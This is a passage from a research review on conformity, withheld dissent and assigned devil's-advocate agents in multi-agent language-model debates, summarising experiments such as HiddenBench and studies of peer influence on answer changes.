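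The peers influenced which way judges changed their verdicts more than how often they changed them. Judges changed between 10.4 and 11.8 per cent of their verdicts in each of the four conditions, but when they saw random verdicts, 89.5 per cent of the changes went towards the random majority.

Reflection alone does not always have such a large effect. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, it left most divided groups without a unanimous answer. Their groups had started out divided on every question counted, and their questions may have been harder. Studies of debate need a reflection-only control because nobody can predict how much of the agreement would have appeared without debate.

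Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, used the control with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The copies disagreed at first on about a fifth of them, and Hao and colleagues analysed 1,040 of these. Each copy answered these questions again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its own first answer. In one it reconsidered alone, in another it saw the other copies' answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning.

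| | Single copies right, disputed questions | Majority vote right, all questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% |
| After reconsidering alone | 42.2% | 77.35% |
| After seeing the others' answers | 44.5% | 77.18% |
| After seeing answers and reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% |

When the copies reconsidered alone, they changed 37 per cent of their answers on the disputed questions. Reading the others' reasoning made individual copies somewhat more accurate than reconsidering alone, but the majority vote was equally accurate either way. Each method led to a correct vote on 107 questions that the other got wrong. The exchange of reasoning also used 57 per cent more text, so reconsidering alone was more efficient in this setting.

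Other models vary widely in how often they change their answers on a second look. On the same kind of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent, both without seeing any peers' answers. A researcher who counted every change during a debate as conformity would therefore wrongly consider Qwen3-Plus extremely conformist.

### Misled or corrected

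Peers influence some agents. Among the GPT-4o copies that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone, 29.3 per cent switched to one of their peers' answers after seeing them. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion from four small models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B). Each model answered 2,500 questions and then saw invented answers attributed to six peers. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave either the right answer or the same wrong one.

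| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers abandoned | 15.6% | 62.9% (peers wrong) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 32.7% | 51.5% (peers right) |

Unanimous wrong peers therefore did 47 points more harm than mixed peers, while unanimous right peers did only 19 points more good. This comparison isn't entirely fair, though. A model can only correct a question it got wrong, and Qu and colleagues acknowledge that these questions are probably harder. The mixed condition also favors the right answer, which already has three votes there, while no wrong answer has more than one. Going from that to six wrong votes is a bigger change than going to six right ones.

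The averages also combine models that behave quite differently. Faced with unanimous peers, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 98.2 per cent of its wrong ones, which means it almost always followed the group. Gemma-2-9B rarely did, giving up 18.4 per cent of its right answers and correcting 5.0 per cent of its wrong ones.

Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison by adjusting for how many peers shared an agent's first answer, and by counting wrong agents only if at least one peer was right. After this adjustment, 33 per cent of the wrong agents adopted a right answer and 24 per cent of the right agents adopted a wrong one. GPT-4o was thus somewhat easier to correct than to mislead when at least one peer was right. However, of the agents that stuck to a wrong answer when reconsidering alone, 49 per cent had no such peer, and only 11 per cent faced a majority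 that was right. Errors that agents share before any conformity begins explain much of the disappointing record of debate.

Bad arguments can also persuade language models. Hao and colleagues took cases in which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and showed it a wrong answer from one peer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64 per cent of the time when the peer gave no reasons and 87 per cent when the peer gave a plausible but wrong explanation. The explanation also raised adoption from 20 to 37 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23 to 54 per cent for Qwen3-Plus. Because of how the researchers chose the cases, we can infer little from these rates about ordinary debates. But the increase is a problem for the argumentative theory, according to which discussion should work when listeners can tell a good argument from a poor one.

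The net effect on a group depends on the task. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On common-sense questions, two rounds of debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in all ten groups, by between 0.8 and 8.0 percentage points. On school arithmetic, debate raised accuracy in six. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error, but a drop in all ten groups is harder to attribute to chance, even though the groups share models.

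None of the simple remedies made agents better at choosing whom to follow. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but they abandoned right answers about as often as before, and sometimes more often. Qu and colleagues asked models to think step by step, which cut the share of right answers lost to unanimous wrong peers from 64 to 37 per cent but also made models less likely to accept corrections. A final instruction to reflect on the conversation had the same two effects, mostly because models returned to their first answer. Hao and colleagues urged the 20 per cent of agents most likely to follow a peer to be more independent. Good and bad switches both became rarer, and accuracy did not detectably change. The last three instructions seem to make models less likely to change their answers, which helps only when the first answer is right.

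### When the lone agent is right

Agents often follow the majority, which is a reason to give extra weight to one that still dissents after a debate. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such a dissenter is right. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions for two rounds and ended with a two-to-one split on 686 of them. The dissenter was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent). The share ranged from 14 per cent on a test of what pronouns refer to, to 47 per cent on common-sense questions. The agents had assigned personalities, including an "auditor" who resists conformity, so some of the dissent was assigned rather than genuine.

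A group should overrule its majority only when the minority is more likely to be right. The minority was right in one split out of four, so siding with it every time would have corrected 175 answers and spoiled as many as 511. All 511 count as spoiled in the analysis by He and colleagues, although the minority and the majority may both have been wrong on some of them.

Knowing when to overrule the majority is difficult. When GPT-4o read the full debates as a judge, it overruled the majority 164 times and was right to do so 70 times, and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. He and colleagues then trained a small statistical classifier on how each debate had gone, including how many endorsements each side's reasoning received and whether the minority had held its position throughout. The classifier overruled the majority 48 times, or in about one split out of fourteen, and was right 39 times. Overall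 accuracy rose from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent, while a perfect rule would have reached 84.3. The gain is slightly overstated because the researchers tuned the classifier's cut-off on the same predictions they used to score it. With a single cut-off for all types of question, the gain was 1.1 points instead of 1.7.

Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o seldom answered correctly when most of its peers were wrong. They varied how many of its four peers gave the right answer, and GPT-4o was correct 6 per cent of the time with no right peer, 14 per cent with one, 61 per cent with two and 89 per cent with three. In most of the student committees, a single supporter of the best pilot was enough for the group to choose that pilot. But the students could find the proof by pooling their facts, while the agents in this test had little to go by except how many peers gave each answer.

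Bigger groups do not seem to solve the problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) collected 3,211 failed debates among open models ranging from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger groups made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a minority that had the right answer. Letting agents look up documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent.

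Pitre and colleagues also found reasoning errors in 35 per cent of both failed and successful debates, but premature agreement in 71 per cent of the failed debates and only 20 per cent of the successful ones. This would suggest that groups fail by not correcting errors rather than by making them. However, the model that labelled the failed debates was prompted to summarise failures, while the model that labelled the successful ones was not given the outcome. Quick agreement is easy to call premature when the answer is known to be wrong.

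### A threshold for speaking up

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, offer a mathematical account of when a right minority can win. In their model, each agent has a private answer and a public one, and each answer is simply right or wrong. In every round an agent sees several others' public answers, and three things can happen when most of them contradict its own:

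- With probability $c$, the *withholding rate*, it states the majority's answer. It then also adopts this answer privately with probability $a$, the *internalisation rate*.
- Otherwise it states its own answer and may reconsider. The probability that it does so is $\rho$ times the share of visible answers that disagree with it.
- An agent that reconsiders ends with the right answer with probability $r$.

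An agent that agrees with the majority also states its own answer, but it can reconsider in the same way if it sees any dissent.

Suppose that nearly everyone in a very large group is wrong and only 100 agents are right. Let $a = 0.5$, $\rho = 1$ and $r = 0.8$. If $c = 0.4$, then 40 of the 100 withhold, and 20 of these lose their right answer. The other 60 speak up. Everyone they see disagrees, so they all reconsider, and 12 of them end up wrong. But each of the 60 statements also prompts, on average, one wrong agent to reconsider, and 48 of those 60 agents end up right. The minority grows to

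$$100 - 20 - 12 + 48 = 116.$$

If $c = 0.7$, 70 of the 100 minority members withhold the right answer, and 35 of those abandon it. The other 30 speak; 6 of them abandon the right answer, but together they persuade 24 others. The minority shrinks from 100 to 83 and will keep shrinking.

The speakers' gains and losses combine into a *net correction rate*, $g = \rho(2r-1)$, which is 0.6 here. In each round the minority is multiplied by

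$$1 - ca + (1-c)g,$$

which gives the same factors of 1.16 and 0.83. The minority grows if this is more than 1, and therefore if $c$ is below the threshold

$$c^* = \frac{g}{g+a} = \frac{0.6}{0.6+0.5} \approx 0.55.$$

The formula ignores a small delay, since agents respond to what others said in the previous round. Including the delay changes the factors to about 1.11 and 0.87, but the threshold stays the same.

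Withholding does lasting damage only because of internalisation. If $a$ were zero, the threshold would be 1. Agents that went along in public would keep their right answers, and the few that spoke up would gradually win the others over. If $a$ were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 0.4. A group above its threshold will still end up right if enough agents are right at the start, so the threshold only determines whether the group can recover from a wrong majority.

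The model's most important assumption is that reconsidering leads towards the truth more often than away from it. If $r$ is one half or less, $g$ is zero or negative, and a small minority that is right cannot grow even when everyone speaks freely. Choi and colleagues' theory, in which debate changes nothing on average, roughly assumes such a value of $r$. The two theories therefore disagree about $r$, which researchers can measure and which may well differ from task to task.

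### Nine models on a hiring task

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates in groups of five copies of one model. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Luna, GLM-5.3-Flash, Ling-3.0-Flash, Nemotron 3 Super, Seed 2.0 Mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Mixtral 8x22B. In the task, a hidden profile, each panel chose between two job candidates. A shared briefing listed three good points for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. The agents' private notes, when combined, contained enough information to reverse this advantage. Between none and three of the five agents had enough in their own notes to see the right answer at once.

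In each of three rounds, an agent gave a public recommendation and could share one of its notes. In a separate call, the system asked it the same question and told it that nobody on the panel would see the reply.

Some groups received no instruction about disagreement. Others were told to answer honestly even if everyone else disagreed, because "A lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". A third set were told that the team valued agreement, that they should defer to the team unless certain, and that they would be evaluated on cohesion as well as correctness. The honesty instruction resembles Nemeth's invitation to debate and criticise in that it doesn't tell anyone which side to take.

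Withholding was lowest with the honesty instruction and highest with the cohesion instruction. As the theory predicts, groups gained less from discussion the further their withholding rate rose above their threshold. The same pattern appeared on a set of medical diagnoses and on the HiddenBench benchmark. But on questions that required agents to combine several documents, the relation was unclear and the estimated net correction was always negative.

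The researchers also set $c$ directly in four of the models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. When they replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, only GPT-4o-mini's groups gained more from discussion. The other three models had no hidden dissent to reveal because their public and private answers already matched.

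That result shows a problem with the word "withholding". Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding if it states the majority's answer after giving a different private answer in the previous round. This includes agents that changed their private answer in the same round as their stated one, perhaps because another agent had shared a convincing note. For the models that reason before answering, the shared evidence and the private answer both favoured the majority in most of the rounds counted as withholding. Much of these models' supposed withholding and internalisation may therefore be ordinary persuasion, although the evidence that persuaded them was often misleading.

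Many recent models reason by writing text for themselves before they answer. Unexpectedly, when this reasoning was switched off in five models and turned down as far as possible in Gemini 3.8 Flash, groups of each model gained more from discussion. They corrected wrong answers more often, and in most cases their private answers followed the majority less, but they did not consistently withhold less information. With reasoning on, agents also tended to share notes that supported their current choice and to withhold those that pointed to the better candidate. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model without such reasoning, used the shared evidence less well, but its agents shared more of the decisive evidence and its groups gained more.

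This can be reconciled with Qu and colleagues' finding that thinking step by step protects models from wrong peers, because their step-by-step prompt also made wrong agents harder to correct, and most agents in the hiring task start with the wrong answer. A habit of defending one's first answer helps on a question one can solve alone but is harmful in a hidden profile, as it was for the students who never discussed the best pilot.

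The equations predict how the groups rank more accurately than how often they succeed. Groups that began with a wrong majority recovered more often than predicted, and they did so when members shared their private notes. The equations track only who states which answer and do not account for new facts.

### What an agent that gives in still represents

*Silent Dissent* examines a model's internal activity rather than its public or private answers, using questions that take two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. The word "Spain" never appears in the conversation. After the model answers correctly, three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as Rome. Just as the model begins to answer again, the researchers translate its internal activity into a ranking of words it is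 close to producing. They check whether "Spain" is among the top hundred and compare it with an unrelated place.

The second and fourth columns below show how often agents gave in. For the agents that gave in, the third and fifth columns show how many percentage points more often the original link appeared than the unrelated place.

| | Gave in | Link above control | Gave in, own first answer hidden | Link above control, answer hidden |
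|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 85 | 89% | 43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 24 | 36% | 37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 22 | 73% | 29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 3 | 71% | 25 |

Agents that stated the majority's answer often still represented the step that led to their own answer. This was true even when the researchers removed the agent's first answer from the conversation, so the agent must have worked out the step again from the question.

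This falls well short of showing that the agent "really believes" Madrid, because anyone who reads a question about the Sagrada Familia is likely to think of Spain, even if they are about to say Rome. The researchers therefore also strengthened the signal for the original link. At the most effective strength, this restored the original answer in 41 per cent of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8 and 9 per cent when they strengthened the signal for an unrelated place. The original link was therefore still usable in at least the two Qwen models. Strengthening it had no effect in Gemma or Llama.

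A missing trace is even weaker evidence. In another test, a coordinator told agents to report a particular wrong answer, whatever they thought. The original link almost disappeared in three of the four models, even though nothing had persuaded the agents. In free debates among three copies, votes based on the answers that the internal activity favoured were no more accurate after the first exchange than votes based on the stated answers.

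### How far the comparison with Asch goes

Language models conform in some of the same ways as people. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, an agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it, and less likely with each additional agent that agreed, much as a single partner made Asch's subjects less likely to conform. But the models also differ from people and from each other. Enlarging Asch's majority beyond three people made little difference to how often his subjects conformed, whereas Gemma conformed to three peers 25 per cent of the time and to five peers only 8 per cent.

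A more basic difference is that language models change many answers even without social pressure. People who match lines alone almost never err, so Asch could attribute nearly all the errors in his groups to the majority. When Hao and colleagues put each question in a set of science questions to GPT-4o three times, in identical form, pairs of its answers differed 22 per cent of the time. It changed 9 per cent of its answers when they showed it a previous answer and asked it to answer again, and 17 per cent when they asked it to reconsider. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, models changed 25 per cent of their answers after six peers had all said they weren't sure. *Silent Dissent* cites work by Yibo Hu and Jiaming Qu showing that part of the apparent conformity of language models appears even when the prompt contains no speaker.

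A request for a second look carries some social meaning. A teacher who asks "are you sure?" usually suspects a mistake, and a model trained on human conversation may respond to that hint. But the hint comes from the questioner, so calling the result majority pressure would be misleading.

The same variability makes private answers hard to interpret. When one of Asch's subjects told the interviewer that he had seen the right line all along, he was reporting something he remembered withholding. A model's private answer comes from a different call than its public answer, with a different instruction. If the two answers differ, the model may have adapted the public one to its audience, or the difference may be due to chance. The difference is evidence of withholding only if it is larger than the difference between two identical private calls. The result also depends on how the answers are requested.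 When Mansuri and colleagues asked for the private and public answers in a single reply, rounds that had counted as internalisation counted as withholding instead.

A person who answers a second time also remembers the first answer and may want to appear consistent. An agent has only the text that the system shows it. Hiding the agent's earlier reply, with the same question and the same three peers, raised the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8 to 89 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often. An engineer can hide that reply by accident when deciding how much of a conversation to pass on.

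## Experiments that assign dissent to language models

Since 2023, researchers have tried to stop debating agents from agreeing too quickly by ordering some of them to disagree.

### The first orders to disagree

Once a language model is confident in an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produces a new idea. To address this, Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, gave each question to two agents and a judge. The first agent presents an answer. The second is told that it disagrees with the first agent's points and is asked for its own reasons and answer. After each round, the judge decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution or should continue.

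They tested this on 200 arithmetic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, how many times does a circle turn if it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius? The answer is four, because going round the larger circle adds one turn to the three suggested by comparing the circumferences. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 26.0 per cent of the puzzles alone, 27.5 per cent after reflecting on its answers, 29.5 per cent with a majority vote among several answers, and 37.0 per cent with the debate.

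The debate solved 15 more puzzles than the vote. Liang and colleagues report setting the randomness of the models' answers to zero. If they did this for the vote too, the vote was combining nearly identical answers, which made it a weak baseline.

They found that debate needed only a modest level of opposition to work well. Smit and colleagues (2024) went further and found that telling such agents to agree more could raise accuracy. Both findings make sense if an order to disagree is a bet that the current answer is wrong. Suppose that a group is right with probability $q$, and that an assigned objection corrects a wrong answer with probability $k$ and spoils a right one with probability $h$. The objection then changes the group's accuracy by

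$$(1-q)k - qh,$$

which is a gain only if $k/h$ is greater than $q/(1-q)$. On the puzzles, where GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 26 per cent of the time, the objection helps if it is more than about a third as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. On questions that a model gets right 80 per cent of the time, it has to be more than four times as likely. Puzzles chosen because the obvious answer is wrong are therefore a favourable test of assigned dissent.

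Ke et al. and the Catfish Agent paper both test dissenting agents in clinical diagnosis, where a team can settle too early on a plausible but wrong answer.

### A benchmark of hidden profiles

Hidden profiles should also favour a dissenter, since the shared facts point every member to a wrong option. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models.

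In one task, four community leaders must decide where to evacuate a village. They all know that West City has well-supplied hotels and lies across a bridge, that East Town offers shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each leader also knows one fact the others don't: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, or a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

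Li and colleagues wrote three tasks, adapted five from experiments on people, and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates. They kept the 57 on which GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80 per cent of the time when they had all the facts and at most 20 per cent when they had only their own.

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta were then tested on every task, ten times each. Single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time on average. When the facts were split among a group, agents were right only 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, while discussion did not improve GPT-5-Nano's accuracy. A model's accuracy with all the facts did not reliably predict its accuracy in a group.

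People also found the three hand-written tasks hard. They chose correctly 12.5 per cent of the time before discussion and 38.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 60.4 per cent when they had all the facts. The corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.8, 23.3 and 73.3 per cent. It therefore did better than people when it had all the facts, but worse when it had to gather them through discussion.

Part of the models' difficulty may come from the instructions. The prompt limited each message to one or two sentences and did not mention that other agents might have different information. In the evacuation task, all the agents already knew seven of the eight facts that each one held. Longer discussion did not solve the problem. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose to 23.3 per cent with 15 rounds of discussion and fell to 13.3 per cent with 20. Larger groups gained less from discussion, with groups of three agents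 improving by 34.8 percentage points and groups of seven by 0.6 points.

### One adversary in a group of four

Li and colleagues next told some members of each four-agent group to take an adversarial, dissenting stance. The table shows the percentage of agents that voted for the right option after the discussion.

| Adversaries in the group | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3 | 49.2 | 34.2 | 37.5 |
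| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3 | 36.1 | 55.6 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.0 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 25.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9 | 30.6 | 36.1 | 27.8 |

One adversary roughly doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's by almost two thirds. We would expect this if dissent helps only when the group would otherwise be wrong. Gemini-2.5-Flash was right 88.9 per cent of the time without an adversary, so an adversary would have to be eight times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one just to keep accuracy the same. A fifth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, fits this explanation less well. It was right 66.7 per cent of the time without adversaries and did best, at 77.8 per cent, with three.

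The evidence is thin. The test appears to have used only the three hand-written tasks, and all five models have since been superseded. For every model except GPT-4.1, the accuracies are multiples of 1/36, as they would be if each came from nine groups of four agents. Gemini-2.5-Flash would then have fallen from 32 correct votes out of 36 to 11. Chance probably doesn't explain a drop that large, but the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

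An adversary can also raise the score without helping the group find the right answer, by breaking up a wrong consensus and scattering the votes. With three options, agents voting at random would be right a third of the time, which is better than GPT-4.1 did without an adversary. Scattered votes may explain all of GPT-5-mini's rise from zero to 36.1 per cent, but GPT-4.1's 49.2 per cent is harder to explain this way.

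The share of correct votes can be misleading when comparing styles of discussion. When the prompt made all four GPT-4.1 agents "very conflictual", 25.8 per cent of their votes were right, slightly more than in an ordinary discussion, but no group had a majority for the right option. With a milder "conflictual" prompt, the share of correct votes was only 1.7 per cent, and with cooperative prompts it was 20 to 24 per cent.

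Prompts about information worked better than prompts about how to treat other agents. Accuracy was 36.7 per cent when the prompt told agents that their information might differ, and 46.7 per cent when it told them to share everything they knew. The second prompt worked about as well as adding one adversary, and the majority chose correctly as often as the average agent did.

### Sharing facts or criticising the favourite

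If sharing facts is what matters, forcing agents to share should help even more. Li and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks by attaching all of an agent's information to its first message. In another version, a "secretary" agent summarised the discussion after each round.

They also devised a short, two-round protocol. In each round, every agent states one or two relevant facts and gives one reason why the current front-runner may be the wrong choice. Each agent then summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and votes.

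| Percentage correct on 18 tasks | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussion with a secretary | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Short protocol | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| All facts in the first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

The protocol raised the figure for a third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 4.3 to 74.3 per cent. It gave every agent the same duty, so no agent was the lone critic.

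The scores in the first row of the table are surprisingly low. After ordinary discussion, GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1 per cent on the benchmark's 58 four-agent tasks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash averaged 55.0 per cent on all 65 tasks. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference, because 15 of the 18 tasks were a random sample, but the discussions may have run under different settings. With the averages from the larger sets as the baseline, the protocol's gain would still be large, though it would be about 48 points instead of 76 for GPT-4.1 and about 18 instead of 55 for Gemini-2.5-Flash.

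Li and colleagues did not test the parts of the protocol separately, so it is unclear whether the criticism helped. It can't be essential, because full disclosure worked better without it. But the protocol doesn't require full disclosure. In the evacuation task, an agent that states two facts in each of two rounds reveals at most four of its eight. If the agents picked these at random, each would have an even chance of including its private fact, and all four private facts would come out only

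$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 \approx 6\%$$

of the time. The agents must usually have chosen better than that. Having to criticise the front-runner may have helped them choose. "The river is just below the bridge" sounds reassuring until someone looks for a reason not to cross it.

The closest thing to a test of this idea comes from Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*. Their system manages a discussion by choosing what to ask for next. After each message, every agent reports how probable it considers each option. A controller then makes one of four requests:

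- to give evidence for or against the leading option (a challenge);
- to explain a view that differs from the group's;
- to state a new fact;
- to contribute evidence, addressed to an agent that has spoken little.

On HiddenBench, groups of 12 different models averaged 83 per cent with a controller that followed fixed rules, compared with 26 per cent when agents took turns. Some of this gain may come from extra computation, since the agents had to report their beliefs after every message and the system tried out alternative requests before choosing one. However, the fixed rules still reached 84 per cent without trying out alternatives, in a version that covered 15 models.

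Babu and colleagues then removed one type of request at a time and averaged the results over four controllers. Accuracy fell by 4.6 points without the requests addressed to quiet agents, by 3.8 points without the requests for new facts, and by 1.2 points without the challenges. Removing the requests to explain a different view made no difference on average.

These differences are small. Each of the 65 tasks is worth 1.5 points, so removing the challenges lowered three controllers' scores by one task each and left the fourth's unchanged. The result doesn't show that challenges are useless, because the remaining requests could bring out the same facts. The challenge is a request for evidence, which is closer to a request for facts than to an order to oppose. The result suggests only that a group gains little from adding a challenge when it already has other ways of getting facts out of its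 members.

### Arguing without changing the answer

Telling agents to disagree reliably changes what they write. In Qian's debates on political and social questions, agents given no instruction about tone strongly agreed with the message they were answering in 64.7 to 92.4 per cent of replies, depending on the group. They strongly agreed in 70.7 to 96.3 per cent when told to seek common ground, but in only 9.5 to 19.3 per cent when told to stress-test each position. However, agents seldom changed their chosen option.

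In a further test, Qian took debates between pairs of different models and instructed one agent to oppose the central conclusion of the message it was answering. The other agent saw the reply but not the instruction. Every instructed agent disagreed, and 76.0 per cent of the recipients disagreed in return, compared with 25.7 per cent at the same point in the original debates. Yet recipients changed their chosen option in only 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in the original debates.

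One model, Qwen3.8-27B, did endorse its reasons less strongly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the forced objection lowered its endorsement of its own earlier statement from 6.76 to 5.54, while the original replies lowered it only to 6.26. Another model, Inkling, showed almost no change in endorsement.

Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, used questions with known answers instead. Five copies of a model discussed a false claim as though it were settled, such as that Napoleon's abnormal shortness drove his campaigns. After four turns they received the correct information, and Arman measured whether the group accepted it. In some discussions, every copy occasionally received a message with instructions to find a distinct flaw, blind spot or counterexample in the consensus, which included the sentence "Dissent is mandatory for this turn". Each condition had 310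 discussions covering 31 false claims.

| Groups that accepted the correction | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No order to dissent | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Orders at random times | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Orders when answers became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |

Orders to dissent clearly helped GPT-4o-mini but not Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the difference in effect between the two models was statistically significant. For GPT-4o-mini, it made no significant difference whether the orders came at random or when the agents' answers had become very similar.

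Gemini's groups were wrong nearly three quarters of the time, so they had many errors to correct, but the objections seldom challenged the mistake itself. In a sample of replies to the order, 94 per cent of Gemini's reworked the false claim instead of giving it up, compared with 24 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. An agent can obey the order by disputing how Napoleon's height drove his campaigns without disputing that he was short. The number of different arguments in a discussion is therefore a poor measure of how willing the group is to reconsider.

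Arman also gave the GPT-4o-mini agents permanent roles, one of them a sceptical contrarian. This lowered the acceptance rate to 35.8 per cent. The other four agents had roles too, so the drop can't be attributed to the contrarian alone, but the result suggests that occasional orders to dissent work better than permanent roles. GPT-4o-mini also helped judge whether groups had accepted the truth, which could have affected the comparison between the two models. The correction came from outside the group, so the experiment tests whether dissent makes a group more open to correction, which is easier than finding the mistake.

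Models don't always stay in an assigned role. *When Roles Fail* (2026) had models argue for and against political statements. A single contradicting fact was enough to make an agent stop defending a statement, while supporting facts undermined the critic's role less. Language models may therefore be more dependable as devil's advocates than as defenders, although a critic that keeps objecting when the facts support the statement isn't necessarily useful.

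### Assigned and genuine dissent

Charlan Nemeth argues for sincere dissent because people react differently to a critic they know is only playing a role. An agent in a debate usually can't react that way, because it isn't told that another agent has been instructed to disagree. But a genuine dissenter has also reached a different answer independently, and that advantage should still matter among models.

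A dissenter's answer can matter more than the arguments for it. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) exposed a model to three scripted peers, whose messages were presented as coming from users. When all three gave the same wrong answer, the model adopted it 75.8 per cent of the time. This fell to 5.3 per cent when one peer instead argued for the right answer, and to 13.3 per cent when that peer gave the right answer without reasons. The answer alone therefore produced almost nine tenths of the reduction. When the messages were presented as output from software tools, the model gave in much more often, but the answer alone still produced about four fifths of the reduction.

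The dissenter in this experiment played much the same role as the truthful partner in Asch's, because the researchers had scripted it to give the right answer. An agent told only to oppose the majority isn't given the right one, so on a question with ten options it may well defend another wrong answer.

No experiment seems to directly compare an agent told to dissent with one that disagreed on its own, using the same amount of computation and a majority vote as the baseline. Qian's experiment with secret orders comes closest, but in the original debates used for comparison, about half of the replies strongly agreed with the other agent. A fairer comparison would use only replies that disagreed. Qian's counts imply that in debates between different models, agents changed their option after about 11 per cent of such replies, compared with 7.7 per cent after forced objections. The difference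 could easily be due to chance, and many of the disagreeing replies came from agents told to be hostile, so their disagreement was not clearly genuine either.

Other designs mix assigned and genuine dissent. In He and colleagues' debates, a lone dissenter might have held out because of its model, its assigned personality or an instruction not to change an answer just because others disagreed. Babu and colleagues send each challenge to the agent whose beliefs differ most from the group's, so the appointed critic is often also a genuine dissenter. That may be a sensible way to choose a critic, but it can't separate the effect of the appointment from that of genuine disagreement. Hao and colleagues studied disagreement that arose from the agents' own first answers and did not order any agent to dissent.

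Debates use a lot of computation, which complicates comparisons with other methods. On a set of hard arithmetic problems in *The Cost of Consensus*, a debate between Qwen and Llama models used three times as much text per problem as having the models correct themselves separately. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, debates among three copies of a small model beat a single copy by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three sets of questions but, like the debates in mixed groups, did not beat a vote that used about as much computation. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) argues that researchers should likewise compare assigned roles with using the same computing budget without roles.

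A vote is a weak baseline on hidden profiles, however, because nearly all the agents start out wrong. A better baseline is to have each agent list what it knows, which took GPT-4.1 to 92.6 per cent without any dissent.

On ordinary questions, researchers could make the missing comparison by choosing cases in which four copies of a model give one answer and a fifth gives another. In one condition, the fifth copy would argue for its own answer. In a second, researchers would tell a copy from the majority to argue for the fifth copy's answer. In a third, they would tell that copy only to oppose the majority, leaving it to choose an alternative. A fourth condition would use the same amount of computation to generate more independent answers and take a vote.

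Comparing the first two conditions would show whether an agent argues better for an answer it reached on its own, and comparing the second and third would show how much it helps to know which alternative to defend. To test Nemeth's claim about listeners, the researchers could send identical objections with and without a note that the critic had been told to object. They would have to identify genuine dissenters by their first answers, because *Silent Dissent* found that an agent that later gives in may still represent the premise behind its original answer. They would also need plenty of questions on which the majority is right, to measure how often a critic persuades the group to abandon a correct answer.

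## Language models as devil's advocates in human groups

When a language model plays devil's advocate in a human meeting, everyone knows that it has no stake in the decision and objects only because someone set it up to do so. It also loses no standing in the group by objecting. Charlan Nemeth believes that listeners must see courage or conviction in a critic for dissent to work, in which case a model should achieve very little. But if the objection alone is enough, a model could do as well as a person, or better, because it has no reason to soften its criticism to please the boss.

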